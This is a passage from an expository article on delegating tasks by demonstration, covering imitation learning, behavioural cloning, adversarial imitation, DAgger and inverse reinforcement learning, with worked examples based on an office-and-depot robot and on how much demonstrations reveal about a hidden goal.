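# Delegation by demonstration: passing on a task by showing it, without stating the goal behind it

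## What it means to delegate a task by showing it

Delegation by demonstration means handing over a task by performing it for a learner to copy, without stating the goal. A clerk may record a series of clicks for a program to repeat, or an engineer may guide a robot arm through a packing routine by hand. The teacher is the person or system that performs the task, and the learner is the system that will take it over. An observer is anyone who watches the behaviour and tries to work out its purpose, which the learner may also do.

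Most research on copying a demonstrated task is called imitation learning, since "delegation by demonstration" is not the name of an established research programme. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define imitation learning as a way for an agent to acquire a rule of behaviour by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Their survey separates work on how an expert solves a task from work on why the expert acts that way. A teacher who delegates by demonstration shows how to do the task without explaining why.

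### Stating, instructing and showing

A manager who wants a robot to run errands can state the goal ("no parcel should wait longer than an hour"), give instructions ("go to the depot at nine, wait ten minutes, come back"), or run the errands by remote control while the robot records.

A stated goal leaves the choice of means to the learner, which can then find a way round a blocked corridor that nobody foresaw. In robotics, the goal is usually stated as a reward function, a numerical score for actions in situations. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that good reward functions are hard to design and that a system can exploit a bad one in ways its designer did not want. Instructions avoid that problem, but someone has to specify an action for every situation the robot might meet, which the textbook describes as very manual and sometimes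 intractable. A teacher who demonstrates the task does not have to design a reward function or specify every action, but the learner has to work out which parts of the recording matter, because much of what a teacher does while performing a task is irrelevant to it.

An instruction such as "go to the depot at nine" can conceal the goal just as a demonstration can. But an instruction describes what the learner should act on, while a demonstration only points to it. Halbert's *SmallStar*, a chapter on an early-1980s office system that users could program by example, illustrates the difference with a list of three files, A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS. A user who types `delete *.BAS` has put the rule into the command. A user who selects A.BAS and A1.BAS with a mouse and deletes them also has a rule in mind, but the recording contains only the result. The rule might be `*.BAS`, `A*.BAS` or `A*.*`.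 All three delete the same files on this list, but they would not if it also held B.BAS or ACCOUNTS.TXT.

How much is lost by showing a task instead of explaining it seems to depend on the task. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) compared the two methods using simulated agents that had to devise their own ways of teaching each other. Demonstration did better on relatively easy tasks, but as difficulty rose, agents that taught through language improved and agents that taught by demonstration got worse. Teaching through language also suffered less when the teacher was not very competent, while the demonstration agents failed to learn from small amounts of data. Simulated agents are a rough model of people, though the paper cites a matching pattern in child development, where young children tend to teach by showing and older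 children and adults by telling. But showing is more robust than explanation to changes in what teacher and learner perceive in common, according to *Show or Tell?* (2020).

### A robot, an office and a depot

A robot, for example, starts at an office. At each step it can stay where it is or move between the office and a depot, and every move succeeds. Its teacher steers it by remote control for a while to show it what to do, but doesn't say why. When the robot is at the office, the teacher moves it to the depot 80% of the time, and when it is at the depot, the teacher keeps it there 80% of the time.

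Four definitions make this story precise enough to calculate with. The symbol *s* stands for the robot's situation, or state (here, the place it is in), and *a* stands for an action.

A **policy**, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. The teacher's policy is π(move | office) = 0.8 and π(stay | office) = 0.2, with π(stay | depot) = 0.8 and π(move | depot) = 0.2. These four numbers describe the teacher's behaviour completely, without reference to a purpose. An imitation learner normally sees only the action the teacher took, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, so it has to estimate these probabilities from a series of single choices.

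A **reward function**, *R*(*s*, *a*), represents the goal as a score for taking action *a* in state *s*. One guess is that this teacher's *R* equals 1 for every action that ends at the depot and 0 for every other action.

The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is worth γ<sup>*t*</sup> times its face value. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and the closer γ comes to 1, the more the distant future weighs. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it brings on average:

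$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If γ is below 1 and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit, this sum stays finite even when the task never ends.

The **occupancy measure** records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting less. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) gives it in this form:

$$\mu_{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P_{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

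The factor (1 − γ) scales the entries so that they add up to 1, so each can be read as a share of the robot's discounted time. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the measure as a relative frequency of visits, discounted by how far in the future they occur.

In the office and depot example, let γ be 0.9. The robot is certain to be at the office at the first step, which has a weight of 0.1. At every later step it is at the depot with probability 0.8, wherever it was before, and those steps together have a weight of 0.9. The depot's share is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for the office. Multiplying each share by the teacher's probabilities gives the full measure.

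| Place | Action | Ends at | Teacher's probability | Occupancy (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Move | Depot | 0.8 | 0.224 |
| Office | Stay | Office | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| Depot | Stay | Depot | 0.8 | 0.576 |
| Depot | Move | Office | 0.2 | 0.144 |

The reason for the exercise is an identity. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the value of a policy as a sum of occupancy times reward, which with the scaling used here becomes

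$$V^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \mu_{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Under the guessed reward, the two rows that end at the depot contribute 0.224 + 0.576 = 0.8, and dividing by 0.1 gives a value of 8. A different reward function would change the total but not the occupancy column, because behaviour enters the formula only through μ and the goal only through *R*. A learner whose behaviour reproduces the occupancy column therefore earns exactly the same reward as the teacher, whatever the teacher's goal was.

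### Two senses of a private goal

"Private" can mean that the teacher never stated the goal or that nobody could infer it. People easily confuse the two, but a goal can be inferred without being stated. The robot's teacher has stated nothing, yet anyone who watches for an hour will conclude that the depot matters more than the office.

Probability theory makes the stronger sense exact. An observer starts with some candidate goals and a degree of belief in each. After the observer sees behaviour *b*, the belief in a goal *g* becomes proportional to *P*(*b*|*g*) × *P*(*g*), the probability of that behaviour under the goal times the earlier belief. The behaviour reveals nothing about the goal only if it was equally probable under every candidate. Suppose the candidates are to be at the depot when parcels arrive, to keep the office empty for painters, and to greet visitors at the office. If the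 first two make the 80% pattern equally probable, no amount of watching will separate them. The greeting goal makes the pattern much less probable, so the observer soon stops believing in it. The observer can therefore learn which of the two places the teacher prefers without learning why. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how much of a reward function an observer can recover in general.

How much an observer needs to watch also depends on what they already know and can see. Someone who has noticed wet paint in the office needs to watch far less. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish recordings of both states and actions from recordings of states alone. This makes no difference when there are only two places and moves never fail, because the sequence of places reveals every action. But in a kitchen or on a computer screen, an observer may see the result of a step without seeing what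 produced it.

Whether the teacher can tell the robot the goal depends on whom the teacher is hiding it from. Suppose the teacher's firm is negotiating a lease on the depot, and the landlord watches the loading bay. The teacher could safely tell the robot about the lease, as long as the robot didn't pass the information on and its trips didn't reveal the plan. But if the robot belongs to a contractor whose engineers can read its memory, the firm has to keep the goal out of the robot, even if everyone on the firm's own staff knows it.

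If a robot is never told the goal and has not worked it out, an engineer who inspects the robot will find no record of it. But the robot's movements may still reveal the goal. If the robot copies the teacher faithfully, it has the teacher's occupancy measure, so a landlord who watches the robot sees the same pattern as one who watched the teacher, and probably sees it for much longer.

### Why a teacher might say nothing

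The same trips to the depot could go unexplained for different reasons. The depot may hold cash, and a thief who heard the explanation would know where to look. Or an employee's medication may arrive there, and the reason for the trips is private. In the case of the lease, a landlord who learned how much of the firm's work depends on the building could ask for a higher rent.

A dispatcher with twenty years' experience may also feel that the robot belongs at the depot most of the time, but be unable to explain why. Skilled workers can often do a task that they couldn't write down as a program or a score, which is one of the main attractions of teaching by demonstration.

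A teacher who is protecting cash, a lease or a diagnosis wants methods that infer goals from behaviour to fail. The dispatcher would be glad if they succeeded, because the learner would then have the rule that the dispatcher could not put into words.

### From recorded programs to imitation learning

Most of the early work came from people in the dispatcher's position or close to it, who had nothing to hide and wanted to avoid writing code. Maulsby and Turransky, in *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology*, name David Canfield Smith's Pygmalion (1975) as the first system for programming by demonstration and date the phrase to 1978. Between 1980 and 1984, Halbert built SmallStar as a simulation of the Xerox Star, an office computer with icons and a mouse. A user pressed a command to start recording, did the task, and stopped the recording. The system then displayed the steps in something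 close to English and could run them again. Halbert (1984), in *Programming by Example*, sums up the idea as "Do What I Did", and commercial workflow recorders still work this way.

Halbert dealt with the problem of the deleted files by having SmallStar attach a default description to each object in the recording. The default identified a document by its name, for instance. If the user had wanted whichever document came first in the folder, the user could open a form and change the description, stating what the demonstration had left unclear. Halbert chose this over inference from examples, which might need many examples and even then could not establish for certain what the user meant. Users in his trials found the descriptions easy to understand, but the method works only for a teacher who is willing and able to say what the choice depended on.

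Other researchers place requirements on the lesson itself. Maulsby and Turransky list conditions that Kurt van Lehn proposed in 1983 for instructing a system successfully. The teacher should show every step and do each one correctly, make invisible objects and relations visible, and introduce at most one new branch per lesson. A teacher who keeps the goal secret will have trouble making invisible relations visible, since the relation between an action and its purpose is often invisible.

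Factories took up the method at about the same time, to cut the cost of programming robots by hand. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes how an operator drove the robot by remote control while the system recorded the gripper's position and the forces on the object. Software then divided the recording into subgoals and the simple movements between them, and turned these into if-then rules built from symbols such as "grasp-object" and "move-above". Some early systems asked the user for more information when a demonstration left something unclear. Later ones compared several demonstrations made under slightly different conditions and treated whatever stayed constant as essential to the task. As the field drew more on studies of imitation in primates and children, "imitation learning" replaced the older name.

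Neural networks removed the need for symbols. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network named ALVINN to steer a converted Chevrolet van using a video camera and a laser rangefinder. It learned from a human driver's responses to the road in under five minutes, and it drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Behavioural cloning means learning to predict the teacher's action in each situation, with no account of the goal. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, applied the idea to complex control tasks by feeding the logged actions of skilled human operators to a program that produced a control strategy. The early clones could do the job, but they were brittle and hard to understand.

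## Copying behaviour without knowing the goal

Early behavioural clones did their tasks without a description of what the tasks were for, and modern ones work the same way. Training compares the learner's behaviour with the teacher's, so it doesn't need the goal. If the learner's behaviour is close enough to the teacher's, its score will also be close to the teacher's under any reward function the teacher could have had in mind.

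### Behavioural cloning step by step

Behavioural cloning turns the recording into an ordinary prediction problem. The teacher performs the task *n* times, and the system stores each situation *s* with the action *a* that the teacher took in it. An engineer then chooses a family of policies π<sub>θ</sub>, usually a neural network whose adjustable weights θ determine how probable each action is in each situation. Training adjusts the weights to make the teacher's recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

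$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t^{i} \mid s_t^{i}\right)$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in each recording. A step adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave probability 1 to the teacher's action, and adds more as that probability approaches zero. Language models that generate text piece by piece train on the same loss (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). Engineers usually hold back part of the recording to check that the network has done more than memorise the examples. For instance, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained their clones on 70% of the recorded pairs and stopped when the error on the other 30% no longer fell.

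In the office-and-depot example, suppose the recording contains 100 visits to the office, and the teacher moved the robot to the depot on 80 of them. If the learner assigns probability *p* to moving, its loss at the office is −80 log *p* − 20 log(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, the loss is 52.6 at *p* = 0.7, 50.0 at *p* = 0.8 and 54.5 at *p* = 0.9. The minimum is at 0.8, the frequency in the recording, and calculating it doesn't involve the reward function.

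A cruder loss counts the steps on which the learner's choice differs from the teacher's. The best fixed choice under this loss is to move every time, which gives 20 mismatches in 100 steps. The learner then never stays, which is an improvement if the teacher's 20 stays were mistakes. But if the teacher was staying to check on something in the office, the learner has dropped part of the task. Someone who doesn't know the goal can't tell why the teacher stayed, so copying the proportions is safer.

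When the teacher is a neural network, it can pass on its whole probability distribution instead of only its choices. This is knowledge distillation, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish from imitation learning. The robot would then get the 0.8 and the 0.2 directly.

### Why a close copy scores well under any goal

The value of a policy (also called its return) is the sum of occupancy times reward, divided by 1 − γ. Return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and the gap between teacher and learner depends only on the difference between their two measures:

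$$V^{\text{teacher}} - V^{\text{learner}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\mu_{\text{teacher}}(s,a)-\mu_{\text{learner}}(s,a)\bigr)R(s,a)$$

Each occupancy measure adds up to 1, so the differences add up to 0. Whatever the teacher has in excess on some rows, the learner has in excess on others. The L1 distance between the measures is the sum of the absolute differences over all rows, so the teacher's excess is exactly half of it. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the worst case for the learner is a reward of 1 on each row where the teacher has the excess and 0 everywhere else. Hence, for every such reward,

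$$\left|V^{\text{teacher}} - V^{\text{learner}}\right| \le \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}\left\lVert\mu_{\text{teacher}}-\mu_{\text{learner}}\right\rVert_1$$

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) contain the equivalent inequality for weights between −1 and 1, where the factor of one half disappears.

Suppose a learner copies the robot's teacher imperfectly, so that it chooses the action that ends at the depot with probability 70% instead of the teacher's 80%. With γ = 0.9, it spends 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of its discounted time at the depot and 0.37 at the office.

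| Place | Action | Teacher's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Move | 0.224 | 0.259 | −0.035 |
| Office | Stay | 0.056 | 0.111 | −0.055 |
| Depot | Stay | 0.576 | 0.441 | +0.135 |
| Depot | Move | 0.144 | 0.189 | −0.045 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.27. Half of that is 0.135, and dividing by 0.1 gives 1.35. The highest possible return is 10 (a reward of 1 at every step), so this learner loses at most 1.35 out of 10, whatever the teacher wanted.

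The sloppy learner falls furthest behind the teacher if the teacher values only staying put at the depot, which earns the teacher 5.76 and the learner 4.41. If the goal is for each action to end at the depot, the teacher earns 8 and the sloppy learner 7. If the teacher prefers the robot to be at the office, the sloppy learner earns more than the teacher, 3.7 against 2.8. The learner that always chooses the depot has a much weaker guarantee, because its occupancy measure is so far from the teacher's that it could earn 3.24 less than the teacher.

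The bound holds only if the teacher's reward depends on the current situation and action, and the learner works in the same environment as the teacher. A loss of 1.35 may be more than the teacher can accept, for example if the robot is moving cash. The bound applies to average returns, so the loss on a given day may be larger.

### Matching features

A robot with a camera rarely meets the same situation twice, so comparing complete occupancy measures row by row is impractical. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shortened the comparison by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For highway driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well, which puts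 them in the same position as the dispatcher.

The reward in situation *s* is *w* · φ(*s*), where φ(*s*) is the list of feature values and *w* is the list of weights. A policy's feature expectations, *F*(π), are its discounted feature totals averaged over runs, and its return is *w* · *F*(π). A learner with the same feature expectations as the teacher therefore earns the same return for every *w*. If their feature expectations are a distance ε apart, and the absolute weights add up to no more than 1, their returns differ by at most ε.

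The algorithm reaches such a match in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the teacher outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning (training a policy to score highly under a given reward) to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

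At the end, the designer can inspect the collected policies and choose one, or the system can pick among them at random in proportions that reproduce the teacher's feature expectations. The number of demonstrations required for the guarantee grows with the number of features, not the number of situations. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. It approached the teacher's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed.

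They also drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that tried to cause as many as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five. In the nice style, the collision feature had a value of 0.0000 for the teacher and 0.0001 for the learner. In the nasty style, the values were 0.1167 for the teacher and 0.1332 for the learner.

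The weights behind these policies mostly make sense, but Abbeel and Ng state that their theory gives no guarantees about them. In the fifth style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, yet the learned reward gave collisions a small positive weight and penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left. The car drove in the demonstrated style even though this reward doesn't match the driver's own description of that style.

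Feature matching guarantees that the learner does as well as the teacher only on goals that the features can express. Suppose the robot's single feature is whether an action ends at the depot. A learner that always leaves the office at once, and stays at the depot about 72% of the time, matches the teacher's total of 8 exactly. But it moves around more, so if the goal were to make as few trips as possible, with a reward of 1 for every stay, the teacher would earn 6.32 and the learner 5.2. Someone has to choose the features, and a teacher who makes sure they cover the real goal reveals part of it.

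### Using a worst-case reward to beat the teacher

Matching works in both directions, since a learner that reproduces a mediocre teacher's feature expectations is guaranteed to be mediocre. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make the general point that imitation learning does not normally aim to outperform the expert. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found a way to do so without learning the reward. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy π and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst beside the teacher:

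$$v^{*} = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \bigl[w\cdot F(\pi) - w\cdot F(\pi_{\text{teacher}})\bigr]$$

The weights must add up to 1 and none may be negative. The learner may also mix several policies at random. The result *v*\* is never below zero because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent moves first, the learner knows the reward and can choose the best policy for it, which is at least as good as the teacher's.

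And *v*\* can be above zero. Suppose the features are parcels collected and battery charge left, and the teacher's route scores 6 and 3 while another route scores 7 and 4. The second route is better by 1 under every permitted weighting, so the learner can take it without knowing which feature matters more. Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such policies by starting with equal weights. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the teacher. With *k* features, the number of rounds needed grows as log *k*, whereas the bound for the earlier algorithm grows as *k* log *k*.

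The improvement depends on knowing that more of each feature is better. If the teacher was running the battery down to test it, the second route makes things worse. A designer who doesn't know whether more of a feature is better or worse can enter each feature twice, once with each sign. But then every gain on one copy is a loss on the other, and the learner can only match the teacher. To beat the teacher with this method, the learner needs some information about the goal from outside the demonstration.

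### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning, doesn't use a feature list. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a second network that classifies pairs of situation *s* and action *a* as the learner's or the teacher's. The learner acts in the environment and records what it does. Training then adjusts the discriminator so that its output *D*(*s*, *a*) moves towards 1 on the learner's pairs and towards 0 on the teacher's. A reinforcement learning step then changes the policy to lower the expected value of log *D*(*s*, *a*). Repeating this cycle pushes the learner towards behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's.

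This connects to the occupancy bound because Ho and Ermon show that the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the two occupancy measures. They also use an earlier proof that each occupancy measure corresponds to only one policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its situation recovers that policy. For the robot at the office, this gives 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.056) = 0.8. A learner that exactly matches the teacher's occupancy measure has therefore copied the teacher's policy.

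"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder ones the method almost always reached at least 70% of the teacher's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the teacher at every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the teacher's performance. Cloning needed less data on one task, reaching with a simple arm. Unlike cloning, the adversarial method requires the learner to practise in the environment, about as much as it would if it were learning from the true reward by trial and error.

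### Rewards that are not the teacher's

Apart from behavioural cloning, each of these methods builds a reward function inside the learner's training.

| Method | Internal reward | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | None | – |
| Feature matching (Abbeel and Ng) | Weights on listed features | What separates the teacher from the policies found so far |
| Game-theoretic version (Syed and Schapire) | Non-negative weights on listed features | Where the learner does worst relative to the teacher |
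| Adversarial imitation (Ho and Ermon) | Discriminator's output | How much a pair of situation and action resembles the teacher's behaviour |

None of these rewards has to be the one the teacher had in mind. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls the adversarial reward an artificial reward function, and *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes it as a surrogate for the similarity between two policies.

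The robot example shows how far such a surrogate can be from a goal. The best discriminator assigns each row the learner's occupancy divided by the sum of the learner's and the teacher's. For the 70% learner, that is 0.43 for staying at the depot and 0.66 for staying at the office, so the cost is lower for the depot. These values converge as the learner improves, and they are 0.5 on every row once it matches the teacher. The reward in the finished system is then the same for every action and contains no preference for the depot, although the robot goes there 80% of the time. Inferring the teacher's actual reward from behaviour is a different and harder problem.

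### How errors compound over a long task

Behavioural cloning measures the learner's errors in situations the teacher reached, but a deployed learner has to act in situations it reached itself. After one wrong action, it may see something that isn't in the recording, and its next action is then little better than a guess. This hardly matters in the office-and-depot example, because the robot is always in one of two places and the recording covers both.

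Suppose there is also a yard behind the depot that the teacher never entered. At each step the learner has a 1% chance of rolling into it by mistake, and once there it gets every step wrong. On average, it makes about 0.5 wrong steps over 10 steps, 2 over 20, and 37 over 100. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit on this effect. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher encounters, and each step of an *H*-step task carries a loss between 0 and 1, then the learner's total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most *H*²ε. This limit quadruples when the task's length doubles, and in some tasks the excess loss does grow that fast.

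*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a learner that copied a human expert in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Recording more of the expert's laps didn't reduce how often the learner fell off, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the learner got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, had always jumped well before reaching them.

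### DAgger

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The teacher demonstrates the task and the learner trains on the recording. The learner then performs the task, and for every situation it gets into, the teacher supplies the action they would have taken. The system adds these labels to the original data, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats. In early rounds the teacher can take the controls for part of the time, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with useless situations.

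The extra cost now grows as *uH*ε, where ε is the error in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. When a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *H* and the advantage disappears. In the kart game, a learner trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. On a handwriting task, where each guess at a letter helps with the next, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

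Letting a half-trained physical robot make mistakes can be risky. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue the original plan.

DAgger also reveals more about the teacher's goal than an ordinary demonstration does, because the learner's mistakes, rather than the teacher, determine which situations come up. Two of the goals considered earlier, meeting parcels at the depot and keeping the office clear for painters, could produce exactly the same pattern of trips, so no amount of watching would distinguish them. But if the learner stops by accident in a corridor between the two places, the teacher's label for that situation can distinguish them. A teacher who cares about parcels will send the robot on to the depot, while one who cares about the painters can leave it where it is.

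Foster and colleagues construct a mathematical version of this, a task with a special situation that the teacher never visits but where its answer would identify which of two policies it is following. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks needs only a handful of runs, however long the task. A learner working from recordings can't use this situation, and neither can standard DAgger, which asks only about situations the learner happens to reach. A teacher with a private goal might therefore agree to answer questions about situations the learner reaches by accident, but should be more careful with a learner that chooses its own questions.

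### How much a long task really costs

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for letting the learner consult the teacher. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the bound had made plain behavioural cloning look worse than it is. The bound of *H*²ε is still correct for a given error rate ε, but their revision concerns how many recordings a learner needs when cloning with the logarithmic loss given above.

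Their proof looks at whole runs of the task. If the learner and the teacher would agree on every action in a run, they earn the same. If they disagree anywhere, the learner loses at most *R*, the largest total reward available in a run, so it doesn't matter how many further errors follow the first. Up to the first disagreement, both would have seen the same situations. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the teacher or the learner is in control, and an error measured on the teacher's recordings carries over to the learner's own runs. For a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

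$$V^{\text{teacher}} - V^{\text{learner}} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of recordings and |Π| the number of policies that the learner could end up with. The length of the task no longer appears separately. Suppose that a task grows from 10 steps to 100, with up to one point available at each step. The older analysis called for a hundred times as many recordings to keep the loss at the same level, and the new one calls for ten times as many. Without further assumptions about the policies, no method that consults the teacher can do better across the board.

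The result requires the learner to use the same network at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger can help. If the teacher acts randomly, like the robot's teacher, who varies between 80% and 20%, the number of recordings may again have to grow with the square of the length, unless no single action makes much difference to the total. Consulting the teacher doesn't prevent this growth.

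The learner must also be able to represent the teacher's policy. Otherwise, an error term that grows with the length of the task can return. Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by giving the learner the same kind of network as the teacher. The learner's shortfall did not grow with task length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complicated teacher. The guarantee doesn't cover a human teacher who reacts to a phone call that the recording doesn't capture, because no function of the recorded situations reproduces that behaviour.

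DAgger still has an advantage when one part of the task is hard to copy but easy to correct. In another construction, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern. A learner with only recordings has to master that pattern, while one that can consult the teacher can get the first action wrong and learn to correct the mistake with its second.

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make cloning more reliable without further input from the teacher. The system keeps the teacher's recordings and, in each new situation, looks up the most similar recorded ones. For each match, a network proposes an action based on what the teacher did there and how the new situation differs, and the system combines the proposals. This discourages sudden changes in behaviour between similar situations, a common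 way for clones to go wrong after drifting off course. Across simulated movement and robotic manipulation tasks, including some with camera images, the method improved on standard cloning by 15% to 46%.

The supporting theory assumes that the teacher's behaviour changes smoothly between situations, so it offers less assurance for tasks with sharp switches, such as braking at a red light. The method needs no new labels from the teacher, which avoids DAgger's extra disclosure. But the deployed learner stores the teacher's original recordings, so any of the contractor's engineers who can read the robot's memory could study the demonstrations themselves as well as the resulting behaviour.

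## What behaviour reveals about the goal

An engineer who reads the demonstrations out of the robot's memory can replay them or try to infer the goal behind them. Inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

Researchers usually want the reward because a copied policy doesn't show what the teacher would do if circumstances changed. Economists have the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales can't show how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated the buyers' preferences and simulated the change. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method, in which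 a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Someone who walks from A to B may like B, but they may equally well dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. The walk is also consistent with indifference, because if every action earns the same reward, no action is a mistake.

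Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman in 1964 and describe how Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell approached it in 2000. Ng and Russell assumed that the teacher always acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the situation. They worked out which rewards fit, found many, and used linear programming to pick the one that separated the teacher's policy most clearly from the alternatives. Later methods use different rules. Shehab and colleagues, for instance, look for the reward that changes least often during the task. Each rule selects a single reward, but the behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the others that fit.

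Another approach is to keep all the answers. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would make sense. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it for a teacher who may fall short of the best possible score by up to ε:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \Bigl\{\, r \;:\; \max_{\pi}\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{teacher}}(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;\le\; \varepsilon \,\Bigr\}$$

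Here μ is the occupancy measure. In this version, no reward can be negative and the rewards must add up to 1, because otherwise rescaling them would change the size of the shortfall. The following compares the robot's teacher, who sends it to the depot 80% of the time, with the best possible policy.

| Candidate goal | Teacher's score | Best score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action is equally good | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
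| End each step at the depot | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Stay put at the depot | 0.576 | 0.900 | 0.324 |
| End each step at the office | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

An observer who believes that the teacher falls short by at most 0.2 can rule out the last two goals. An observer who assumes the teacher is perfect (ε = 0) must also rule out the depot goal. A perfect teacher mixes two actions only if they are equally good in the long run, so this observer concludes that it makes no difference where the robot goes. The conclusion depends heavily on how competent the observer thinks the teacher is. An observer who sets ε too low rules out the true goal.

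Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Suppose a colleague also drives the robot through the yard behind the depot, which the teacher never entered, and spends 20% of the discounted time there. One reward that fits the original teacher perfectly gives 0.25 to each of the four actions at the office and the depot, and nothing in the yard. The colleague scores 0.20 under it, a shortfall of 0.05. If the observer knows that the colleague's true shortfall is smaller, this reward is ruled out, and time in the yard must be worth something. Kim and colleagues also prove that several imperfect demonstrators, if they cover enough ground between them, can reveal which rewards fit an ideal teacher whom nobody has recorded, so employees' mistakes won't necessarily hide what a firm wants.

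### A formula for every reward that fits

The answer is more precise for a Boltzmann-rational teacher, who chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*V*(*s*′)]. The value of a situation, *V*(*s*), is the logarithm of the sum of exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the available actions. This makes it slightly higher than the average value of those actions, since the model gives a bonus for varied behaviour. The teacher's policy is then π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

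$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

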